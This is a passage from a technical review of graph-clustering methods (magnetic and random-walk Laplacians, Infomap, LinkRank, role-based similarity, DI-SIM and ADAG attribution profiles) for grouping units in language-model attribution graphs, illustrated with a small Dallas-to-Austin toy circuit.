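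Fanuel and colleagues recommend an angle of 90 degrees for graphs without two-way links, because it gives direction the most weight. In a deep network, this angle makes the phases wrap round many times. Gong and colleagues saw a mild version of this in an artificial network with five levels in a line, where the best angle was 60 degrees and the last level still ended up near the first. Fitting 32 layers and an output into one turn requires an angle of about 11 degrees. Noël used nearly the same angle, 0.2 radians, which made the check on passive sentences weak but is about right for keeping 30 levels apart. However, shortcuts have very little effect at this angle. In a single feed-forward loop, the smallest eigenvalue is about 60 times smaller at 0.2 radians than at 90 degrees.

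Some evidence suggests that the phases can be useful on acyclic graphs, although it comes from prediction rather than clustering. Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DTA-GT*, train a model to predict the accuracy and speed of small neural networks from their wiring diagrams. They compared coordinates from the magnetic Laplacian with those from the ordinary symmetric one, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The scores are rank correlations between predictions and true values, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

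| Benchmark and target | Symmetric Laplacian | Magnetic Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, accuracy | 0.689 | 0.695 |
| NAS-Bench-101, speed | 0.862 | 0.865 |
| NAS-Bench-201, accuracy | 0.715 | 0.802 |
| NAS-Bench-201, speed | 0.819 | 0.838 |

The gain is large in only one of the four rows. But both versions also received each node's depth as an input, so the improvement in that row probably doesn't come from depth information alone.

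### Chung's Laplacian needs a walk that can return

Chung (2005), in *Laplacians and the Cheeger Inequality for Directed Graphs*, deals with direction without complex numbers, by using a random walk. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the walker steps from one node to another. The stationary distribution gives the share of time that an endless walk spends at each node, and Π is the diagonal matrix of these shares. The normalised Laplacian is then

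L = I − ½(Π^½ P Π^−½ + Π^−½ Pᵀ Π^½)

L is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. Chung's Cheeger inequality, h²/2 ≤ λ ≤ 2h, links the smallest non-zero eigenvalue λ to how well the graph splits. Here h is the lowest probability that a walker in a group leaves it on the next step, among all groups that account for at most half of the walker's time.

In a feed-forward graph, the walk runs to the output and stops. Even if we let the walker stay there forever, its share of time at every other node is zero, and the formula divides by zero. The walker must be able to reach every node from every other node. A common remedy is teleportation, which occasionally moves the walker to a random node, but this starts walks in the middle of the network. *Nonlinear Laplacian for Digraphs and Its Applications to Network Analysis* (Yoshida, 2016) avoids the stationary distribution, but its operator is not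 an ordinary matrix.

Joining the output back to the inputs seems more natural. If the walker in the toy circuit goes from Austin to Dallas or "capital" with equal probability, it spends 1/3 of its time at Austin, 1/6 at each token and 1/12 at each feature. A walker in {Dallas, T1, T2} leaves on the next step with probability 1/2, and no group has a lower probability of leaving, so Chung's criterion favours the pathways.

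For attribution graphs, the pruning step used by Ameisen and colleagues already does most of the computation. Its backward walk ends at tokens and error nodes, and we only have to send it back to the output each time. The traffic on each edge is then proportional to the score that the pruning step calculates. However, L averages a matrix with its transpose, so it is the ordinary normalised Laplacian of the graph with traffic as its undirected edge weights. Direction affects only how much traffic each edge carries. Researchers could get the same result by symmetrising the pruning scores and adding the return edges.

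### Taking depth out before clustering

Depth dominates the leading eigenvectors, so one could remove it first, most simply by using each node's level to reverse the phases. If every edge goes up one level, this leaves A + Aᵀ, so removing depth is the same as symmetrising. On a graph with shortcuts, some phases remain, and they mark where routes of different length meet.

If the levels aren't obvious, a formula from ecology can estimate them. Ecologists give each species a trophic level based on its place in the food chain. Gong and colleagues use a version that chooses levels h to minimize the average of (h(v) − h(u) − 1)² over all edges from u to v, with heavier edges counting for more, which only requires solving one set of linear equations. For the feed-forward loop, the levels are 0, 2/3 and 4/3, matching the phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. In the toy circuit with the Dallas shortcut,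 "capital" is at 0, Dallas at 0.5, the "say a capital" features at 1, the Texas features at 1.25 and Austin at 2.

The remaining average error is zero exactly when every edge climbs one level, and in that case complex numbers add only information about depth. The error is 1/9 for the feed-forward loop and 1/18 for the toy circuit with its shortcut. Calculating it for a real attribution graph before choosing a method would take very little time and would help with the choice.

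Another option is to discard the leading eigenvectors. In the toy circuit, discarding the ±√6 pair leaves only the pair that separates the pathways. Similarly, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters short token sequences by the sensitivity of parts of a language model to each sequence, but first removes a component common to all sequences that would otherwise dominate the distances.

In deep graphs, the layers form a chain, and the first few eigenvectors mostly describe that chain. For example, a 32-layer graph might contain two equal pathways, with each unit sending three quarters of its weight to its own pathway in the next layer and a quarter to the other. The first 11 pairs of eigenvectors depend only on depth, and the pathways first appear in the twelfth. An analyst who discarded one pair and kept the next few would still get bands of layers. *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in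 Graphs* (Macgregor, 2023) shows that using fewer eigenvectors can improve results when the groups themselves form a pattern such as a ring or grid, but here it would make the pathways even harder to find.

The layered null model from the discussion of modularity works better here. Before forming H, we compute the weight expected between each pair of units from their totals and the total between their layers, and subtract it from the actual weight. In the toy circuit, the edges into Austin disappear, each real edge from a token to a feature becomes +½, and each missing one becomes −½. The eigenvalues are then ±√2 and zeros, so the depth pair is gone and the pathway pair is unchanged. In the 32-layer example, the same subtraction removes all 11 depth pairs.

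In these idealised graphs, no edge skips a layer. If some edges did, Speidel and colleagues' null model would be the natural one to subtract, but it wouldn't remove depth as cleanly. Even after subtraction, the Hermitian method assigns no similarity to nodes an odd number of levels apart. To recover pathways, an analyst would also have to reverse the phases and use only the positive eigenvalues. The Hermitian method can work for roles without modification.

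## Clustering by where flow stays

Chung's Laplacian uses a random walk to turn a directed graph into a symmetric matrix. Other methods use the walk directly to look for groups of nodes that a walker takes a long time to leave. A popular one is the map equation, which scores a division of the graph by the number of bits needed to describe the walker's route. The search algorithm Infomap minimises this number.

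### Describing a walk in bits

The map equation starts from each node's visit rate, the share of steps the walker spends there in the long run (Smiljanić, Blöcker and colleagues, 2023, *Community Detection with the Map Equation and Infomap*). For the toy Dallas circuit, with Austin joined back to both tokens with equal probability, the rates found earlier are 1/3 for Austin, 1/6 for each token and 1/12 for each feature.

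Imagine sending the walker's route to someone as a string of bits, with one codeword for each node. The best code uses short codewords for frequent nodes. A node with visit rate p needs about log₂(1/p) bits, so the average for the closed circuit is

(1/3) log₂ 3 + (1/3) log₂ 6 + (1/3) log₂ 12 = 2.585 bits per step.

Dividing the graph into groups lets the code reuse short codewords, much as two towns can both have a Station Road. The price is that the code must also record every change of group. The map equation adds up these costs:

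L = q H(Q) + Σ pₘ H(Pₘ)

In the first term, q is the probability per step that the walker enters a new group, and H(Q) is the average number of bits needed to name that group. The second term sums over the groups. Each group m has its own codebook, with a codeword for every node and one for leaving. The rate pₘ is how often the walker visits the group's nodes or leaves the group, and H(Pₘ) is the average length of the codewords used.

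For the pathway division, the walker crosses from a Texas feature to Austin on one step in six, and from Austin to Dallas on another one in six. The costs are:

| Part of the code | Uses per step | Bits per use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next group | 1/3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Dallas, T1, T2, exit | 1/2 | 1.918 | 0.959 |
| capital, S1, S2, Austin, exit | 5/6 | 2.122 | 1.768 |
| Total | | | 3.061 |

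(The code lengths don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The pathway division takes 3.061 bits and no division takes 2.585, so minimizing the map equation leaves the circuit undivided. The role division takes far more, 4.585 bits, because the walker changes group on every step.

Infomap begins like Louvain, moving single nodes and then whole groups, but it chooses the moves that shorten the code most. It then moves single nodes again, and also splits groups into subgroups and tries moving those. It can add groups within groups if that shortens the code further. The search can stop before it finds the best division, so Smiljanić and colleagues run it repeatedly with different random seeds until new runs stop producing new kinds of division.

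### A walk that can't come back

The edges from Austin back to the tokens are not part of the model. Without them, the walker ends at the output and every other node's visit rate is zero, as with Chung's Laplacian. Vitvitskyi, Araújo and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What makes a good feedforward computational graph?* for graphs with a single final node and a walker that can also pause at any node. The map equation then has nothing to compress, so researchers have to decide how the walker returns from the output before they run Infomap.

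The usual solution is teleportation, in which the walker occasionally jumps at random. Lambiotte and Rosvall (2011), in *Ranking and clustering of nodes in networks with smart teleportation*, compare several versions. Jumps can be recorded, meaning that the code has to describe them, or unrecorded, and they can go to a random node or a random edge. On artificial directed networks with 1,000 nodes, Infomap with unrecorded jumps recovered the planted groups even when 70% of each node's edges left its group, and the jump rate made almost no difference. Recorded jumps blurred the groups, because a jump between two groups looks like an edge between them. Unrecorded jumps also gave more stable divisions on all eight real networks tested.

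The Infomap documentation page *Flow and random walks* gives the current defaults for directed graphs. The random walker jumps on 15% of steps, and whenever it reaches a node with no outgoing edges. To jump, it picks an edge with probability proportional to the edge's weight and moves to that edge's source node. Infomap does not record these jumps.

Lambiotte and Rosvall's results don't carry over easily to attribution graphs. Most of their networks contain many cycles, so jumps are a small correction to a walk that mostly follows edges. But in the toy circuit, 45% of the walker's moves under Infomap's defaults are jumps, because every walk reaches Austin within two steps. The two tokens also have a visit rate of zero, because no edge leads into them and Infomap doesn't count jumps as visits. In a real graph, the same would be true of all token and error nodes, however much they contribute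 to the output.

A second remedy is to connect the output back to the inputs. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) calculates maximum flow through a transformer's attention by adding one node that feeds all the inputs and another that collects the outputs. Joining those two nodes would close the loop. But the researcher has to choose how often the walker returns to each token, and equal odds are arbitrary. The loop also doesn't match how the model works. The model's output becomes an input when it generates the next word, but "Austin" enters as a new token and doesn't lead back to "Dallas".

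We can avoid setting arbitrary odds by using the pruning step's backward walk and returning it to the output each time it ends, because the graph then determines where each walk ends. A unit's visit rate is its influence score divided by the average number of steps in a loop, so the walk spends most of its time on units that matter for the answer. In the toy circuit, this gives the same visit rates and code lengths as the forward loop. In a real graph, many loops would end at error nodes. For the "telephone" prompt, which has a replacement score of 0.61, 39% would.

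The table shows how much the remedy matters by comparing the bits needed per step under three ways of treating the toy circuit. Where there are jumps, the jump rate is 15%. In the last column, Austin is in a group by itself.

| How the walker returns | Undivided | Two pathways | Two pathways, Austin separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from Austin to tokens | 2.585 | 3.061 | 3.585 |
| Recorded jumps to any node | 2.445 | 3.169 | 3.825 |
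| Unrecorded jumps (Infomap's default) | 1.637 | 1.434 | 1.286 |

The default setting, which leaves jumps unrecorded, reverses the result. Splitting the circuit now shortens the code, and putting Austin in its own group shortens it further. The walker enters the Dallas and "capital" groups only by jumping, so the code never records which pathway the walker starts on. This omission is harmless on a web of hyperlinks, but on a feed-forward graph it removes one of the main ways that separate pathways lengthen the code.

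Infomap's website describes the walker as a measurement device, not a claim about the system, which is a fair defence of using a walk that the model doesn't perform. But two people could run Infomap on the same attribution graph and get different groups only because they returned the walker in different ways. For attribution graphs, the backward walk with a return to the output seems the easiest to justify. Anyone who uses the defaults should at least check whether the groups stay the same when the walker is returned in a different way.

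### How deep a pathway has to be

The map equation can split a larger graph even when it has a closed loop. In this example, two separate pathways with one unit per layer meet only at a shared output, which leads back to the start of either pathway with equal probability. The table shows the bits per step for pathways of different depths when each pathway is its own group and the output belongs to one of them. In the last column, the pathway without the output is also split in two.

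| Layers before the output | Undivided | Two pathways | One pathway also cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.122 | 3.126 | 3.192 |
| 5 | 3.418 | 3.292 | 3.292 |
| 6 | 3.664 | 3.441 | 3.377 |

Splitting shortens the code with five layers but narrowly fails to with four. Making the layers wider doesn't help, because replacing each unit with ten interchangeable ones adds the same number of bits to every column. The result depends on how many steps the walker takes before it changes group. Splitting into two equally busy groups shortens the code only if the walker crosses between them on fewer than about one step in five.

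In the last column, splitting one pathway in two gives the same code length as leaving it whole at five layers, and a shorter one at six. Smiljanić and colleagues call this new problem the field-of-view limit, the map equation's tendency to break a large group into smaller ones in sparse, stretched-out regions. They add that the opposite problem, the resolution limit, affects the map equation less than it affects modularity.

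The 32-layer example from the discussion of spectral clustering shows how serious this can be. Each of its two pathways sends a quarter of its weight to the other at every layer. Suppose each layer has one unit per pathway, and the last layer connects back to the first in the same proportions. Describing each step of the flow takes 6 bits if the graph is undivided, 6.152 if it is divided by pathway, and 4.652 if it is cut into eight bands of four layers. Infomap would therefore divide the graph by depth instead of by pathway, much as the leading eigenvectors did.

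One remedy is to change the Markov time, which is roughly the number of steps the walker takes between codewords. At a higher value, the walker changes group more often from one codeword to the next, which favours larger groups. For the six-layer pathways, a Markov time of 1.3 is enough to give the whole pathways the shortest description again, at 3.605 bits against 3.623 with the cut and 3.664 undivided. Changing the Markov time doesn't work for the 32-layer example. A walker there stays in a pathway for four steps on average but takes 16 to cross half the layers, so slicing by depth always gives a shorter description than separating the pathways.

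Real attribution graphs also have edges that skip layers, so the walker can reach the output in far fewer steps than there are layers. Vitvitskyi and colleagues calculate how long a walker needs to reach the final node in two extreme cases. In a simple chain, the time grows in proportion to the number of nodes. When every node has an edge to every later one, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Skip edges may therefore keep Infomap from cutting a graph into bands, but they may also make it harder for any pathway to hold the walker for five steps. Only measurement can settle whether real graphs have pathways in the narrow range where Infomap would keep them whole.

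### LinkRank and longer walks

Kim, Son and Jeong (2009), in *LinkRank*, keep the walk but replace the code with a score built like modularity. The LinkRank of an edge, Lᵢⱼ, is the visit rate of its source multiplied by the probability that the walker takes that edge next. The score of a division is

Q = Σ (Lᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ)

where π is a node's visit rate and the sum runs over pairs of nodes in the same group. The first part is the share of steps that stay within a group. The second is the share we would expect if the walker's next node didn't depend on its current one.

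In the closed toy circuit, two thirds of the walker's steps stay within a group under the pathway division, and the expected share is 5/9, so the division scores 1/9. An undivided graph always scores 0, so LinkRank splits the circuit, while the map equation doesn't. LinkRank requires less separation between groups. It splits two equally busy groups as long as the walker crosses between them on fewer than half of its steps.

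LinkRank still has the same problem with depth as the standard null models for modularity, because the term πᵢπⱼ is positive even for two units in the same layer, which can't be linked. On the 32-layer example, it scores the division into two pathways at 0.25 and the division into eight bands at 0.625. Kim and colleagues also warn that the method suits only graphs where something passes along the edges in the direction they point. Attribution graphs meet that condition, but a network of neighbouring words in a text doesn't.

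Markov stability generalises this kind of score to walks of any length. *The stability of a graph partition* (Delvenne, Schaub and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the probability that the walker is in the same group at the start and after t steps, minus the probability that two independent walkers are in the same group. With t = 1, stability equals modularity on an undirected graph, and on a directed graph it matches LinkRank apart from the jumps. Longer walks generally give larger groups. Delvenne and colleagues look for divisions that stay the best over a wide range of t, rather than choosing one value.

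Longer walks need care on a feed-forward graph, as the toy circuit shows. Each loop takes exactly three steps, so the pathway division scores 1/9 at one step, −1/18 at two and 1/9 again at three. *Random Walks, Markov Processes and the Multiscale Modular Organization of Complex Networks*, which sets out the same measure, defines its baseline for walks without such a fixed period, as the 2015 paper states. Delvenne and colleagues handle periodic walks by taking the lowest score over all walks up to length t. By that rule, the pathway division scores −1/18 from two steps onwards, which is worse than no division. They also describe a walker that waits a random time at each node, which smooths out the periodic pattern. Including the shortcut from Dallas to Austin would also break the pattern, since loops would then take either two or three steps.

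Very long walks are of little use for telling pathways apart, because all pathways meet at the output and where a walker goes from there doesn't depend on how it arrived. Only walks shorter than the typical path from input to output can show which pathway the walker was on.

*Flow graphs* (2010) shows that the stability of a division under any walk equals its modularity on a graph whose edges are weighted by that walk's flow. Researchers can therefore try different walks with existing software, by building this graph for each walk and running Louvain on it.

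Pedreschi, Lambiotte and Bovet (2024), in *Community detection on directed networks with missing edges*, use a variant that follows the edges forwards in one walk and backwards in another. It groups two nodes if walkers starting from them are likely to end up in the same place. This is closer to grouping by role than by where flow stays. Before the forward walk, the method deletes every node without outgoing edges, then repeats the deletion until no such nodes remain. In the toy circuit, this removes Austin, then the four features, then both tokens. Any acyclic graph disappears entirely unless the researcher closes the loop first.

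### Negative weights

None of these walks can use the negative weights of inhibitory edges directly, because a probability can't be negative. One option is to drop those edges, but this removes the record of inhibition. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) set negative values to zero before running Louvain on correlations between attention heads.

The alternative is to let the walker follow the size of each weight and store the sign separately. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) do this in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*. Their networks consist of artificial neurons that send each other brief pulses, and activity can circulate within a group, so the map equation is a natural fit. They fix the groups in advance and use the map equation to adjust the connections during training so that activity tends to stay inside each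 group. On CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this raised the average score over training by 65 to 87 points compared with the same network without the adjustment. The result is evidence that training can create groups that hold flow, but it doesn't show whether Infomap can find functional modules in a network that wasn't trained this way.

Storing the sign is also easier in their networks, where each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. A learned feature in a language model can raise one unit and suppress another, so each edge needs its own sign. A walk on absolute values ignores these signs, so it can group a unit with the units it suppresses. Researchers could check for this after clustering by adding up the positive and negative weights separately within each group.

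### Units that belong to more than one group

All the methods so far put each node in exactly one group, which is awkward for the Austin node because both pathways end there. Memory networks allow it to be in both pathways' groups.

In a memory network, the walker's next step can depend on where it came from. Smiljanić and colleagues represent this by splitting a node into several state nodes, one for each relevant history. Infomap groups the state nodes, so the original node can belong to several groups. If two of its state nodes are in the same group, they share a codeword.

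Suppose a walker that reaches Austin from a Texas feature always returns to Dallas, and one that arrives from a "say a capital" feature always returns to "capital". The two pathways become separate loops that share Austin. Describing the walk takes 1.918 bits per step with two overlapping groups, compared with 2.585 without a division, so the map equation splits the circuit. But this separation was built into the return rule. Smiljanić and colleagues say that memory ideally comes from data on real multi-step routes, and a single attribution graph contains no such data. In the linearised model, what a unit passes on doesn't depend on which source activated it, so a walk without memory is the correct description.

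Memory is easier to justify when a graph combines several token positions or prompts. Merging a feature's copies at different positions into one node creates false paths, which separate state nodes would help the walker avoid. They would also let a feature belong to one group on prompts about geography and another on prompts about sport. In Infomap's version for networks with several layers (here prompts or positions, not transformer layers), the walker usually stays within a layer but switches to another at a rate the user chooses. Setting that rate to zero would keep the prompts apart, while a higher rate would favour groups that recur across them. No published study seems to have tried this on a language model's attribution graphs.

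### Groups that come from missing edges

The map equation also finds too many groups when edges are missing. *Mapping flows on sparse networks with missing links* (Smiljanić, Edler and Rosvall, 2020) illustrates this with a small network of three communities, in which Infomap reported thirteen after a large share of the edges was removed. An entropy calculated from a few observations is too low on average, so describing the walker's movement within small groups seems to take fewer bits than it does. Missing edges between groups also make it seem that the walker rarely moves from one group to another.

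Their Bayesian remedy starts by assuming that the network is random, with about ln N edges per node, where N is the number of nodes. The observed edges outweigh this assumption as they accumulate. A random network with fewer edges splits into disconnected pieces, while assuming many more would hide real groups. When one artificial network had lost more than 70% of its edges, the corrected method scored leaving it undivided as better than the planted division, which is sensible with so little evidence left.

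The 2020 method covers directed graphs only when the edge weights are measured flows. The later tutorial extends it to directed graphs in general by mixing the observed step probabilities with assumed ones. The assumed probabilities can have a large influence. Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning left 55 nodes in one graph, and ln 55 is about 4, so if all its edges had equal weight, half the steps from a node with four outgoing edges would follow the assumed probabilities and half the observed ones.

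Like modularity's standard null models, the standard assumption allows edges in an attribution graph that a transformer can't have. Smiljanić and colleagues already have a version for bipartite graphs that allows edges only between the two sets of nodes. A similar change would allow edges only between pairs of nodes that respect the order of the layers. Pruning is a harder problem because it removes weak edges rather than random ones. Many of these weak edges may cross between groups, and the Bayesian method has no information about them.

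Researchers can test for overfitting without choosing a prior. The 2020 paper suggests finding groups in one part of the data and checking whether they also shorten the code for the rest. The two parts should be equal in size, because the standard map equation underestimates the code length more when there are fewer edges. With attribution graphs, researchers could average the graphs from half the prompts, run Infomap, and apply the groups to the other half. If the code for that half is longer with the groups than without them, the groups probably reflect the particular prompts or the pruning.

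## Grouping units by shared inputs and outputs

Density and flow methods are unlikely to group the toy circuit's two Texas features, T1 and T2, because no edge joins them. Role-based grouping compares units by their inputs and outputs, which is close to how researchers build supernodes by hand.

### Counting shared neighbours

The idea comes from the study of scientific citations. *On Fractional Approach to Analysis of Linked Networks* (2019) traces it to Kessler, who in 1963 proposed linking two papers that cite the same paper. In 1973, Small and Marshakova added the reverse, linking two papers that the same later paper cites.

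Both links are easy to calculate from the adjacency matrix A, where rows are sources and columns are targets. In an unweighted graph, each entry of AAᵀ is the number of targets that two nodes share, and each entry of AᵀA is the number of sources they share. In the toy circuit, all four middle features feed Austin, so the AAᵀ entry for any two of them is 1. Only T1 and T2 share Dallas as a source, and only S1 and S2 share "capital". Adding the two matrices gives 2 for T1 and T2 but 1 for T1 and S1.

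Malliaros and Vazirgiannis describe this sum, which Satuluri and Parthasarathy proposed, as a way to symmetrise a graph without discarding direction. The result is an undirected graph, so any ordinary clustering algorithm can use it. Its new edges include one between T1 and T2, so even Leiden can now return the Texas pair. Reversing a single edge of the original graph changes the sum but not A + Aᵀ. The sum is also one part of H², the square of the Hermitian matrix.

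Comparing units by their shared neighbours handles inhibition better than random walks do. With weighted edges, the similarity of two units is the sum of the products of their weights to each common target. A target raises the similarity if both units excite it or both suppress it, and lowers it if one excites it and the other suppresses it. The clustering algorithm therefore has to accept negative similarities.

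Hubs are a bigger problem. Many units in an attribution graph feed the output directly, and many receive signal from the marker that opens every text, so a large share of pairs have a neighbour in common that says little about their function. Satuluri and Parthasarathy's degree-discounted version makes such neighbours count for less. *Lead-lag detection and network clustering for multivariate time series* (2022) gives the formula for weighted graphs:

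Dₒ^−½ A Dᵢ^−½ Aᵀ Dₒ^−½ + Dᵢ^−½ Aᵀ Dₒ^−½ A Dᵢ^−½

Here Dₒ and Dᵢ are diagonal matrices of the nodes' outgoing and incoming totals. With signed edges, the totals would have to use absolute values. Four features feed into Austin, so sharing it as a target now adds only 1/√4 = 0.5. Sharing Dallas as a source adds 1/√2 = 0.71, because Dallas has two outgoing edges. The similarity is then 1.21 for T1 and T2 and 0.5 for T1 and S1.

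The discount changes the outcome even in this small example. Suppose we ignore each node's similarity to itself and compute undirected modularity on the new graph. With the plain sum, splitting the four features into their two pairs scores 0, the same as leaving them together. With the discount, the split scores 0.047, so Louvain would separate the pairs.

### Following whole paths

Two units can have the same function without sharing any direct neighbour. For example, two Texas features might each raise "Austin" through a different "say Austin" feature. To address such cases, Sun and Parthasarathy (2018), in *Symmetrization for Embedding Directed Graphs*, add an edge from each node to every node it can reach within a chosen number of steps, then apply the degree-discounted formula. They also reduce the similarity of nodes at different heights in the hierarchy and give less weight to shared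 targets that are farther away.

In an attribution graph, reaching the same node is weak evidence that two units share a role, because almost every unit that survives pruning can reach the output. Even in the toy circuit, Dallas and T1 share a target once two steps are allowed. The discount for height would reduce that false match, but it could also reduce true ones, such as the match between Llama's two Texas neurons in layers 6 and 21. Comparing path strengths seems better than checking only whether a path exists, and the pruning step already calculates those strengths.

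*Role-based similarity in directed networks* (2010) describes each node by how many incoming and outgoing paths of each length it has, then compares these descriptions. Two nodes with identical connectivity get a similarity score of 1, while a node with only outgoing connections and a node with only incoming connections get a score of 0. *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2015) applies the method to the nervous system of a small worm.

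However, counting paths ignores where they lead. T1 and S1 each have one incoming path and one outgoing path, so the pair scores 1, the same as T1 and T2. Clustering the toy circuit this way returns its three layers. The method groups nodes that have the same kind of position in the graph, but the units in a supernode need to share specific sources and targets.

### Senders, receivers and blocks

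Adding AAᵀ to AᵀA forces each node into one group for both its inputs and its outputs. Rohe, Qin and Yu (2012), in *Co-clustering for directed graphs*, keep the two apart with an algorithm called DI-SIM. It works as follows:

1. Divide each edge by the square root of its source's outgoing total times its target's incoming total. Adding a constant to every total beforehand stops weakly connected nodes from distorting the result.
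2. Calculate the leading singular vectors of this matrix. The left vectors give each node coordinates that depend on where it sends, and the right vectors give coordinates that depend on where it receives from.
3. Rescale each node's coordinates to length 1, then run k-means separately on the two sets.

The toy circuit has three sending clusters. Dallas and "capital" each form one, and all four features together form the third. Austin sends nothing. The receiving clusters are the Texas pair, the "say a capital" pair and Austin. Neither set of clusters alone divides the nodes by role, but grouping the nodes that match in both sets does.

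Rohe and colleagues tested a version of DI-SIM on hyperlinks between political blogs from the 2004 US election. Of 549 well-connected blogs, 543 had matching sending and receiving clusters. The other six mostly received links from one political side and sent links to the other. A mismatch like this would be normal in an attribution graph, because a unit's sources and targets lie in different layers, so researchers couldn't use it to pick out unusual units the way Rohe and colleagues did with the blogs.

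In *Community detection for directed networks revisited using bimodularity*, Cionca, Chan and Van De Ville (2025) pair each sending group with a receiving group. Their score, bimodularity, is the share of edge weight that runs from sending groups to their paired receiving groups, minus the share expected under the null model. To find the pairs, they cluster edges instead of nodes, so a node can belong to several pairs. In one pair from the worm's nervous system, sensory neurons in the body send signals to a few key neurons in the head, and in another, those head neurons send signals to the neurons that move the body.

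The role division of the toy circuit has negative modularity but scores well on bimodularity. Pairing Dallas with the Texas features, "capital" with the "say a capital" features, and all four features with Austin captures all eight edges. The standard directed null expects three, so bimodularity is 5/8, or 0.625. But merging the first two pairs, which leaves only the layers separated, still scores 0.5. The layered null model would again be the better choice, because it gives 0.25 to the three pairs and 0 to the merged version.

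A stochastic block model turns the idea of a role into a statistical model. Two nodes belong to the same block if they have the same probability of sending an edge to any given node, and the same probability of receiving one from it. Rohe and colleagues generalise this to separate sending and receiving blocks. The expected adjacency matrix is then

E(A) = Y B Zᵀ

where Y records each node's sending block, Z records its receiving block, and B contains the probability of an edge between each pair of blocks. An earlier directed model, which Wang and Wong proposed in 1987, has only one set of blocks. *Spectral clustering algorithms for the detection of clusters* (2018) points out that finding blocks from singular vectors is much like clustering the shared-neighbour graph.

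The role division fits the toy circuit perfectly, because any two groups have either every possible edge in one direction between them or none. The pathway division fits badly, because only two of the six possible directed edges within {Dallas, T1, T2} exist, and a block model would have to treat that pattern as chance. The matrix B is useful in itself, since it amounts to a supernode diagram with a strength for each arrow.

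A block model fits perfectly if every node has its own block, so it needs a penalty for extra blocks. Strong and weak features can share a block only if the model gives each node its own rates of sending and receiving, as the degree-corrected version does. Rohe and colleagues prove that, under that version, the fraction of nodes DI-SIM misplaces approaches zero as the graph grows, provided the average number of edges per node also grows fast enough. This result gives little assurance for a pruned graph of 55 nodes.

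### Upstream and downstream groups can disagree

An early study of small networks suggests that it matters whether researchers compare units by their inputs or their outputs, because units with similar inputs can have different outputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units.

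Lange and colleagues measured the similarity of units within a layer in eight ways. The four upstream measures compared how units' activations vary across images and how they respond to small changes in the pixels. The four downstream measures compared units' effects on the output and on the training loss. For each measure, they searched for the division of units into groups with the highest modularity.

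Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about the clusters, and so did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. The researchers had expected all eight measures to give broadly consistent results. The same split appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training weakened it slightly, so it seems to come largely from how such networks work rather than from anything they learn.

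These networks are tiny, and most of the measures ignore whether an effect is positive or negative, so the size of the disagreement may be different in language models. Even so, a method that compares only inputs or only outputs needs a justification for leaving out the other.

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised modularity more than other kinds of regularisation did. They attribute this to redundancy, because dropout pushes units to become near-copies of each other. If a role-based group in a language model consists of near-copies, ablating one unit may have little effect, and only ablating the whole group will reveal its function.

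### Attribution profiles

In *ADAG*, their automatic pipeline for neuron graphs, Arora and colleagues require grouped neurons to be similar in both inputs and outputs. For each neuron on each prompt, they calculate an attribution profile with two parts. The input part lists how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt. The output part lists how much the neuron contributes to the score of each of the top next tokens (five by default). Both parts count influence through the whole network, so neurons can be grouped even if they work through different intermediates.

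To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG takes the cosine similarity of their input parts, a, and of their output parts, c. Negative values become zero. It then takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac/(a + c)

The harmonic mean is zero if either similarity is zero, so a pair with matching outputs but unrelated inputs scores zero. ADAG then averages the result over prompts. Because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the overall size of a list, the arbitrary scale of a learned feature wouldn't affect the score.

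In the toy circuit, T1 and T2 get all their input from Dallas and both raise Austin, so a and c are 1 and the similarity is 1. T1 and S1 have the same output but no input in common, so their similarity is 0, whereas an ordinary mean would give 0.5. The table compares this measure with the others.

| Measure | T1 and T2 | T1 and S1 |
|---|---|---|
| A + Aᵀ | 0 | 0 |
| Shared sources plus shared targets | 2 | 1 |
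| The same, degree-discounted | 1.21 | 0.50 |
| Number of paths | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution profiles | 1 | 0 |

The last step is ordinary spectral clustering with the normalised Laplacian, and the researcher chooses the number of clusters by hand. The similarity matrix is symmetric, so no directed method is necessary. The matrix still takes edge direction into account, unlike the sum of A and its transpose, because ADAG has already compared inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs.

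The profiles also lose the order of steps within a pathway, because the clustering step never uses the edges between neurons. If Dallas feeds f, f feeds g, and g feeds Austin, then f and g both get everything from Dallas and both raise Austin. Their similarity is 1, even though f drives g. In a less extreme case, a "say Austin" feature that gets half its input from Dallas and half from "capital" would have a similarity of 0.83 to T1, which is high for units at different steps of the computation. Using several prompts and several possible answers should help separate such units. For example, a Texas neuron may also promote the answer "Texas", while a "say Austin" neuron should not.

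### How well ADAG's clusters hold together

Arora and colleagues compared nine methods for clustering neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. They wanted clusters of similar neurons, of fairly even size, that don't mix neurons with opposing effects. The table shows six of the methods. An opposing pair is two neurons in the same cluster whose effects have opposite signs on every listed output. Size variation is the standard deviation of cluster sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest.

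| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 clusters | Opposing pairs, 64 clusters | Size variation, 16 clusters | Silhouette, 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian (ADAG) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 1.3% | 11.7% | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| Plain mean with negatives set to zero, normalised | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Plain mean rescaled to run from 0 to 1, unnormalised | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.97 | 0.07 |
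| K-means on the joined profiles | 14.4% | 10.3% | 2.97 | −0.06 |
| Spectral clustering of the joined profiles | 20.2% | 22.5% | 3.81 | −0.17 |

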